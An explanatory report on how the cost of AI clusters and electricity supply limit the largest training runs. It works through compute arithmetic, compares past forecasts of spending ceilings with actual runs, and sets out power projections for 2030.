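# How the cost of clusters and the supply of electricity limit the largest AI training runs

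## How the size of a training run sets its cost and its demand for electricity

A training run is the single, final computation that produces an artificial intelligence model. For weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips process a very large body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Bigger runs have generally produced more capable models, so developers keep building bigger clusters. A cluster is the set of chips that work together on one computation, along with their servers, network, building and power supply.

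The largest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt (GW) of electrical capacity, enough to supply roughly a million American homes, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Forecasters start from the same arithmetic but have disagreed since 2018 about what will stop the growth. Some expected developers to run out of money, and others expected a shortage of electricity, often at training-run sizes (10^24 to 10^26 FLOP) that developers have since passed. A third group points to the supply of chips and the time construction takes.

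### From operations to chips

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × duration

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for one chip. Utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Several of the runs below used the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI puts its peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. At 40% utilization over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 of them. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips if the chip type, utilization and duration stay the same.

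| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power at the site | Price of the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.5 MW | $11 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 5.5 MW | $110 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 55 MW | $1.1 billion |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 550 MW | $11 billion |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 5.5 GW | $110 billion |

The price column assumes $34,000 per chip, the H100's release price in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It excludes the servers, the network and the building. It also reflects the full price of buying the chips, which is more than the cost of using them for one run, since they are used for other work afterwards.

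Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the assumption that chips run at 40% of their peak. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, for which the identity gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI separately calculates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The two figures match if the chips ran at 38% of their peak.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 on its own draws up to 700 watts. The table's figure is about 1,700 watts per chip because it includes everything else at the site. Epoch AI splits the difference into two factors in its estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Switches and other computing gear multiply the chip's draw by 2.03, bringing it to about 1,420 watts, known as IT power. Cooling and electrical losses multiply that by a further 1.2, bringing it to about 1,700 watts, known as facility power.

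A headline figure in gigawatts can refer to a data center's IT power or to the power of the whole facility, and the gap is large enough to make comparisons misleading. Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that own very large data centers) and 1.4 times for everyone else. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's draw by 2.44 to estimate the whole site's draw, which means that only about 41% of the site's electricity reaches the chips that do the training.

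The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the power is measured for the IT equipment or the whole facility. A data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's model, and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Roughly two thirds of the cost is for servers and networking. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 5.5 GW cluster in the last row of the table would cost about $165 billion, compared with $110 billion for its chips alone.

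Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every generation of chip because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. The power used per dollar of chips has therefore stayed roughly flat, so a developer that spends ten times as much on chips needs about ten times as much electricity, whichever generation it buys. Because better chips relax both limits together, it is hard to tell from the hardware whether money or electricity is the tighter limit. That depends on whether a developer will find it harder to raise $30 billion or to secure a gigawatt.

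### What newer chips change

The table is pessimistic for a run started today. A GB200-generation chip reaches 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's specification for a rack of 72 works out to twice that per chip, because the company usually quotes speeds "with sparsity". This shortcut skips part of the arithmetic, and frontier training runs mostly don't use it. Using NVIDIA's figure in the identity would therefore give half the number of chips needed.

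Power per chip also rises, but by less than speed. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 GW powers about 3.7 million of these chips, or 2.7 kW each. At the same 40% utilization over 90 days, a 10^27 FLOP run then takes about 130,000 chips and 350 MW, compared with 320,000 chips and 550 MW for H100s. According to Lockwood, a rack reportedly costs around $3 million, so the racks would cost a little over $5 billion.

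Lower precision makes a bigger difference. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and most frontier runs now appear to use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. That would halve the requirement again, to about 65,000 chips and 175 MW. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would reduce the power needed further. Nvidia lists a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 7 × 10^20 in 8-bit. At those speeds, a 10^27 FLOP run would take 200 MW in 16-bit arithmetic and under 50 MW in 8-bit.

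The last figure may be too optimistic, because it is based on the seller's peak speed and 40% of such a high peak may be out of reach. Epoch AI assumed only 30% for the GB200 cluster above. Lower precision is also unlikely to add much more, since number formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Further gains would have to come mainly from the chips themselves, which improve more slowly, at about 40% more computation per watt each year.

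### Where real runs fall

| Model | Public since | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

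The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM are calculated from the model and data sizes that OpenAI and Google published, using the standard six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Runs had passed 10^24 operations by April 2022 at the latest, and they passed 10^25 with GPT-4. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Models are sometimes released long after their training runs end. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, about seven months before its public release.

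These estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the run, using the identity above with rougher inputs, and it grades the result "low-precision". When a developer discloses too little for that method, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it already knew, this second method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

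Even the Grok 4 figure relies on what Epoch AI calls vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the chips would have had to average 56% of their 16-bit peak, which is high, or 28% of their 8-bit peak, which is more plausible.

The overall growth trend is more certain than the estimate for any single run. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold every 17 months. Earlier work by Epoch AI used 4× a year. Compute grew by a factor of 22 in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which is almost exactly 5× a year. Citing Epoch AI, IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of past growth to larger numbers of chips, a third to longer runs and the remainder to better chips.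 The cost of a run has risen more slowly than its compute, at 3.5× a year, because each dollar buys more computation each year.

Has the trend held since Grok 4? Nobody outside the companies can say for certain. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no reliable public estimate of training compute, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. OpenAI did describe GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as the product of its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman gave Stratechery the same chip count and declined to discuss the model's internal details. The chips were of the GB200 generation, by the account of Nvidia's chief executive in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. (The article's text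 speaks of 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. At about 120 kilowatts a rack, they would draw 12 GW.)

A hundred thousand such chips, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6 × 10^27 in 8-bit, and draw around 270 MW. If training compute had grown 5× a year since GPT-4, the largest run of September 2026 would use about 6 × 10^27 operations. OpenAI would have needed most of a year to perform that many on 100,000 chips in 8-bit arithmetic. It may have used many more chips than it disclosed, or run them at still lower precision. If not, Astra is well below the trend, and growth in the largest runs has slowed since early 2025.

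If it has slowed, the size of the largest sites is probably not the reason. In December 2025, the largest data center could already have done more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The largest one known now, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions as the table, it could perform nearly 5 × 10^27 operations if it were used for a single run for 90 days. But developers rarely use a whole site for one run, and they also need chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to serving its users and half to research and training.

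### When a limit binds

To train a model at a given scale, a developer needs enough money, chips and electric power by the same date. The binding limit is whichever of these keeps runs smaller than developers would otherwise choose, so relaxing the others would not make runs larger.

Suppose a developer wants to do a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s. It has the $11 billion and a contract for 320,000 chips, but its site can supply only 200 MW. The power supply limits the run to about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and buying more H100s would not raise that limit. More money would help only if the developer spent it on more power or on chips that use less power for the same computation.

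Developers sometimes choose smaller training runs for reasons other than cost or electricity supply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, in a year when OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. A shortage of power or chips is a poor explanation for that drop. Epoch AI connects it to post-training, the training a model gets after its main pass through the data, which developers could at the time scale up much faster than the main pass. Similarly, if Astra turns out to be below the trend, the gap alone won't show that OpenAI reached a limit.

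A high price for electricity is different from a shortage of it, and the price alone is unlikely to make a developer abandon a frontier model. Grok 4's training run used about 310 gigawatt-hours and cost about $490 million. At Epoch AI's assumed range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million. Doubling the price of power would have raised the cost of the run by about an eighth at most.

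Cheap electricity is no use to a developer that has the chips but lacks a large enough power connection. The United States has around 1,200 GW of installed generating capacity, so even the 5.5 GW cluster in the last row of the table would take less than half a percent of it. The difficulty is getting that much power to one place by a given date. Epoch AI reports that the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that sites for a 1 GW data center exist but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. The connection also has to cover the cluster's peak demand, although the average draw during training is only about three quarters of that peak.

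So a low electricity price is not evidence against the view that power will limit training runs. A developer can overcome part of a shortage by paying for its own power plant, which supplies electricity sooner but at a higher price. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how much of the shortage developers can overcome this way, and how quickly.

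## The view that money runs out first

A developer that is short of electricity can pay for its own power plant if it has enough money. The oldest argument for a limit on training runs is that developers will run out of money before they run out of electricity.

The cost of the largest runs has grown about 3.5× a year, and no company's revenue and no country's economy keeps up that pace for long. At some point a run will therefore cost the most that anyone is able or willing to pay. After that, developers can enlarge their runs only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which is about 1.4× a year, compared with the 5× a year they have averaged since 2020. The time left is:

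Years to the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ cost now) ÷ log(yearly growth in cost)

The argument is strong because the date when money runs out barely depends on the spending ceiling. Grok 4 cost $490 million in July 2025. If costs grow 3.5× a year from there, a run will cost $20 billion in mid-2028, $300 billion (about 1% of American GDP) in late 2030, and the whole of American GDP in 2034. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold, from 1% of GDP to all of it, delays the date by less than four years.

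The growth rate matters much more. If the cost only doubled each year, the $300 billion run would arrive in 2034 instead of 2030. The argument also assumes a fixed ceiling, although revenue from a larger model may pay for an even larger one.

### The 2018 trend and the first ceilings

The debate began with a trend reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI's researchers estimated the compute used to train well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. They found that it had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. They thought most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

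They conceded that cost would eventually limit the trend. But the largest runs of the day used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long the money would last. The compute of the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, and the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The calculation has a small slip: it treats years per tenfold increase as tenfold increases per year. The right figures are about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which would bring the dates below forward by a few months.)

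Carey started from $10 million, a rough guess for AlphaGo Zero including the experiments that preceded the final run, and set two ceilings:

- A private company could spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would get there in 3.5 to 4.5 years, in 2022 or early 2023.
- The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. That would take 5 to 6 years, until 2023 or 2024.

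If new chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, which gives Carey's outer limit of ten years. He called all of these upper bounds, since growth could stop earlier if AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology, a prediction Carey thought bold.

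The 1% ceiling recurs in this literature, and it is higher than the peak spending of the projects that inspired it. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo program, or $244 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. (Carey's source for a figure near 1% divides three years of Manhattan Project spending by one year of GDP.) Epoch AI calculates that Apollo-sized spending for three years could buy a run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 240 times Grok 4, so even a government that stopped at 1% could fund runs much larger than today's.

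Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a different lesson from the same data and gave no ceiling or date. Many readers had taken the compute trend OpenAI reported as a sign that very capable systems were close. Garfinkel pointed out that people already knew how much progress AI had made, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. The growth would also be harder to sustain. On this reading, progress would slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level. He compared AI with drug development, where people usually treat rapidly rising research spending as bad news.

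His point about returns depends on past returns being a guide to future ones, not on Carey's dates. He allowed that someone might have good reasons to treat AI differently from other fields.

### Later ceilings

Ajeya Cotra assumed much slower growth in spending in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, guessing the compute required from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. In her main scenario, the most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumes that this GDP grows 3% a year, so spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s.

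Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. With spending growing 1.4× a year, the compute used in the largest runs would grow only 1.9× a year after 2025. In her model, growth therefore slows sharply long before spending reaches its ceiling. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, according to Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. That date also depends on how much compute such a system needs and how quickly algorithms improve, so the revision doesn't by itself imply an earlier spending ceiling.

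In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 2018 growth rate, a doubling of compute every 3.4 months. They calculated when a single model would cost as much as the American economy produces in a year. If hardware prices stayed flat, that would happen in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, it would happen in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. They added that by the end of 2025, a model on this trend would need every accelerator in every data center for three years.

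Lohn and Musser offered these dates as proof that the trend had to break. They expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly, and CSET suggested in its summary that the slowdown "may have already begun". They concluded that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

By 2023 forecasters had better data and a lower estimate of cost growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of a run grows 3.1× a year. If that growth continued from the $3.27 million cost of Minerva, a 2022 Google model, a run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021, by 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. Epoch AI also made a best-guess forecast that allowed for slower growth in costs.

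Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a similar case that year in *This can't go on(?)*. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Heim warned the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer also quotes Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, as saying that training costs were roughly tripling each year. If costs start at the "more than" $100 million that Sam Altman gave for GPT-4 and triple each year, they reach American GDP in about 2034.

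Heim didn't claim that anybody would spend that much. To justify even 1% of GDP on one run, he told Meyer, "the capabilities need to be quite good." This version of the spending limit is the most defensible because it depends on what the models can do, but it is also much harder to predict when training runs will reach it.

Economists reached a similar position by considering productivity. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, called the path of investment unsustainable without significant productivity gains. It said training costs rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. The 2017 figure greatly exaggerates the growth, since AlphaGo Zero cost millions of dollars that year. But Bruegel's condition about productivity doesn't depend on that figure, and it is close to Heim's.

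### How the forecasts did

These writers made two claims that are easy to confuse. They said that the growth rate of 2018 could not last, and that training runs would stall at a particular cost, or at the amount of compute it buys.

The first claim proved right sooner than expected. The trend described in *AI and compute* ended at about the time it was published. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times as much compute, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

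But rapid growth stopped at around $10 million a run, a tiny fraction of Carey's private ceiling. Google and Amazon could have paid for far more. Readers who commented on the 2021 note disagreed about the cause. One relayed a suggestion that disruptions in supply and demand were to blame and might be temporary. Another argued that research money is finite and that a single enormous model needs a purpose, either as a source of revenue or as an experiment where size matters. The second explanation fits what happened next, since rapid growth resumed once language models had shown that scale was worthwhile. It supports a weaker version of the money argument, in which developers stop increasing their spending when it reaches what they think a model is worth, long before they run out of cash.

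The second claim has done badly. Some of these forecasts can be compared directly with the runs that followed:

| Forecast | Date | Forecast cost of the largest run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 2022 | $20 billion | More than $100 million (GPT-4) |
| Cotra | 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million (Grok 4) |
| Epoch AI, trend continued | Mid-2025 | $96 million | About $490 million (Grok 4) |
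| CSET, trend continued | June 2026 to May 2027 | All of US GDP | No public estimate |

The costs are not strictly comparable, because Altman didn't explain what his figure for GPT-4 covered and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of Grok 4, but the gap in Carey's row is far too large for that to matter.

Carey got the growth rate wrong. Training compute grew about 3,100-fold between AlphaGo Zero, the largest run known in July 2018, and Grok 4 seven years later. That is 3.2× a year, while the trend required at least 10×. His estimate of hardware prices was sound, since an improvement of 1.4× a year makes compute ten times cheaper in about seven years, within his range of 4 to 12. His ceiling on private spending was probably too low. He based it on research budgets of about $20 billion, but American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion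 in 2025, according to figures in the newsletter Import AI. No single run has yet reached that ceiling.

Lohn and Musser also got the growth rate wrong, as they suspected. Their most optimistic assumption about hardware, that compute per dollar would double every two years, was about right, but it moved their date by only eleven months. They did very well when they priced particular models instead of extrapolating the trend. They guessed that GPT-4 would take 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI later estimated its compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

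They were less accurate about who would pay. They estimated that training a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost over $2 billion and take 83,000 chips a year, and remarked that a nation-state could afford it. At the chip speed they assumed, that run would use about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than a private company used to train Grok 3 within three years of the report. Its successor, Grok 4, used slightly more compute and cost about a quarter of their estimate. They also expected efficiency gains to replace massive increases in compute, but those increases continued.

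Epoch AI's extrapolation missed in the other direction. Spending in mid-2025 was five times what the trend implied, apparently because the starting point of $3.27 million was far too low. GPT-4 finished training at almost the same time as Minerva, and Altman's figure for it is some 30 times higher. Starting from Altman's figure would have given $2.7 billion, overshooting Grok 4's cost about as badly, so the right starting cost is uncertain and the 2032 date could be off by a few years in either direction. It is too early to judge Heim's mid-2030s date.

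Cotra's forecast of the level of spending was the closest, within a factor of about two. It is still unclear whether she was right about the growth that follows. If GPT-6 Astra used only about 100,000 chips for 90 days, the largest known run grew between 1.5× and 2.7× a year from Grok 4 to Astra, depending on the precision of the arithmetic used in training. That range includes Cotra's 1.9×, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a change of trend.

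None of these forecasts that training runs would stall at a ceiling has come true yet. This doesn't refute the general argument, because no known run has cost close to 1% of GDP.

### A slowdown after 2027 to 2029

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, gave the argument its current form in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). Nesov looks at the price of the whole training system, while earlier forecasters mostly counted the much smaller share of it used up by one run.

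| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Trend continued | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Trend continued | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the largest system grows about 160-fold, or 3.55× a year. The compute used in whole runs grows faster, at 5× a year, partly because runs have also grown longer. The cost of a system rises 2.35× a year from 2024 to 2026, and Nesov extends that rate to get $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He calls the first figure "borderline plausible" and doubts that anyone would pay the second unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then.

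Once spending stops rising, training systems get faster only through better hardware. Their speed then grows 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×, and doubles in about two years instead of under seven months. This is what Nesov means by growth that is three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

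Several replies to the post questioned the rate of 1.4× a year. One argued that competition could remove most of Nvidia's profit margin, which would make data centers with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that this would happen only once. A saving of about 60% equals 2.8 years of progress at 1.4× a year, and he expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take about 22 years.

Another reply was based on chip supply. If factories keep expanding output by 1.3× a year and each chip improves by 1.2×, compute grows 1.56× a year even if the share used for training stays the same. The slowdown would then be a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7. Nesov doubted that more wafers would help if cost was the limit, since wafers are becoming harder to make and are unlikely to get cheaper. His objection seems right for a fixed budget. Both sides expect a large slowdown, and their estimates differ by less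 than the uncertainty about when spending will level off.

That date depends on an assumption about revenue, which Nesov later made explicit. A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs a company $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic could each plausibly reach about $100 billion of revenue through wider adoption, without much better models. That would pay for about 5 GW each for all their work, from research to serving customers. If the trend continued, a single training system would need 5 GW by 2028. The growth of training systems therefore has to slow unless models become significantly more capable.

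Revenue is growing quickly. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI was about two thirds of the way to Nesov's figure. Reuters reported a slightly lower figure for Anthropic in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Both figures project recent sales over a full year, and neither company had actually earned that much in a year. At Nesov's ratio of 5 GW per $100 billion, they would support around 3.5 GW at OpenAI and a little over 3 GW at Anthropic. Because models have also improved in the meantime, this growth doesn't cleanly show what adoption alone can earn. It is closer to the exception Nesov allowed for, in which revenue from better models funds larger ones.

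Suppose a company keeps up with the trend by training on a 5 GW system in 2028, and uses another 5 GW to serve customers, matching the even split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. At Nesov's ratio, it would need $200 billion of revenue to support the full 10 GW. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 1.7× a year for two years, starting from $70 billion in September 2026. That is fast for a company of its size, but American spending on AI compute grew 2.4× a year between 2023 and 2025. On these numbers, revenue no longer looks like a reason to expect a slowdown as early as 2027.

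By 2030, however, the training system becomes another 5.5 times as expensive on Nesov's trend. By the same ratio, each company that wants to keep pace would then need about $1.1 trillion of revenue. Lenders and richer parent companies could cover part of the gap for a time, but they would want evidence that the revenue was coming. A plateau around the end of the decade therefore remains plausible unless AI companies' revenue grows to many times its 2026 level.

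Nesov's table may also overstate how fully developers use the systems they can already afford. His 2026 system could perform a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least twice what Astra's disclosed chip count implies. If that count is roughly accurate, a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the gap, because revenue was growing fast at the time.

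## The view that electricity runs out first

Training compute has grown much faster than chip efficiency, and developers have made up the difference by using more power and training for longer. But a data center can draw only as much power as its grid connection and its own generators supply. If that supply grows more slowly than the power a run needs, developers will reach its limit while they can still afford a bigger cluster.

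### How fast power per run grows

The power a run needs depends on its size, its length and the efficiency of the hardware:

Power = training compute ÷ (duration × operations per joule)

A joule is one watt for one second. Operations per joule has to be measured for the whole site, including the electricity that goes into cooling. The yearly growth rates are related in the same way:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

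*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, gives a worked example. Each year, training compute grows 4×, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient. The power a run needs then grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27× a year, doubling about every ten months. This is close to the 2.2× a year that EPRI and Epoch AI measured for the largest runs between 2018 and 2025. If compute grows 5× a year instead, the same formula gives 2.8×.

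The efficiency figure is uncertain. Computation per watt improved 26% a year across 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. EPRI takes the average, 33%. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could at best provide a further one-time doubling of efficiency. Spread over five years, that would add about 15% a year and bring the total to about 52%. But most frontier runs already appear to use 8-bit numbers, so much of this gain may already have been made.

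Duration is even harder to predict. Training runs for notable models have lengthened by 26% a year since 2010, and those for the largest models by about 50% a year since 2018. Many frontier runs now last around 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks falling behind its competitors. EPRI therefore assumes growth of only 10% to 20% a year. At 15%, a run would last about 200 days in 2030. Slower growth in duration raises the power forecast, because developers have to fit the same computation into less time.

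That last step is open to doubt. Developers who can't extend their runs might build bigger clusters, as the formula assumes, or accept slower growth in compute. They might also use more efficient chips to train larger models instead of to save electricity. EPRI acknowledges both problems, so it also gives a simpler forecast that continues the past growth in power.

The largest data centers give a rough check on the arithmetic. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates are 3.3× and 2.3× a year, which implies that computation per watt grew 1.4× a year. (The check is only partly independent, since Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's power from its chips.)

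If a site's power stops growing, runs there can grow only through better efficiency and longer training. With efficiency improving 1.4× a year and no change in duration, compute would also grow 1.4× a year, about the same as under a fixed budget. Raising the limit on a site's power doesn't delay this for long, because power demand growing 2.27× a year goes from 1 GW to 5 GW in about two years.

xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis shows how low the ceiling can start. It began operating in 2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines on site, according to Latitude Media. At 1,700 watts per chip, the grid connection alone could have run about 4,700 H100s. Colossus had 100,000 of them within weeks, and EPRI puts its peak demand at around 150 MW.

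### Three projections for 2030

The earliest of the three main projections is *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, which the policy research institute RAND published in January 2025. It extrapolates two trends. Growth in chip supply implies that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027. Growth in training compute implies that a training run could need up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Going from 1 GW to 8 GW in two years is growth of 2.8× a year. The formula gives the same rate if compute grows 4× a year, efficiency improves 1.4× a year and runs stop getting longer.

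Three months later, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, each on a single campus. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The speed of these systems grew 2.5× a year and their power demand grew 2.0× a year (90% interval 1.6× to 2.2×). The leading system drew 13 MW in 2019 and about 300 MW in March 2025.

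If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW. The growth rates are better supported than these 2030 figures. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and for many sites Pilz and colleagues had to estimate power from the number and type of chips.

EPRI and Epoch AI built their August 2025 projection from the formula. They assumed that compute would grow 4.2× a year (with an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×), efficiency by 33% to 52% and duration by 10% to 20%, and drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result was power growth of 2.6× a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2× and 2.9×. The largest run's power demand would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

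| Projection | What it measures | Starting point | Growth a year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Training at one location | – | 2.8× (implied, 2028–2030) | Up to 1 GW | 8 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | Largest AI supercomputer | 300 MW, March 2025 | About 2× | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Largest training run | About 100 MW, early 2025 | 2.2–2.9× | 1–2 GW | 4–16 GW |

The projections agree less than their similar results for 2030 suggest, because two differences roughly cancel out. Pilz and colleagues start from the largest site, which drew about three times as much power as EPRI's starting figure for the largest run. But EPRI's central growth rate is 2.6× a year rather than 2×, a difference that compounds to a factor of 3.7 over five years.

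Forecasting the largest site is also different from forecasting the largest run. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required. A 9 GW site in 2030 therefore doesn't imply a 9 GW run, and runs could grow faster than sites for several years if developers devoted a larger share of each site to a single run.

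EPRI's range of 4 GW to 16 GW is wide mostly because growth compounds. Growing 2.9× a year instead of 2.2× makes a fourfold difference after five years. The high end requires compute to keep growing at its past rate even if runs almost stop getting longer, which EPRI doubts would happen. IFP, a Washington think tank, made a forecast based on companies' plans that falls near the low end. It expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have about a million chips and consume around 5 GW, if enough power was available.

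The three projections are also not independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI researchers worked on two of them, and EPRI cites the supercomputer data of Pilz and colleagues to support its own trend.

All three forecast developers' demand for electricity. Epoch AI notes that its projection with EPRI doesn't model in detail whether suppliers could meet that demand. To conclude that electricity is the binding limit, one also has to judge how much a single site can get and whether money and chips would run out later.

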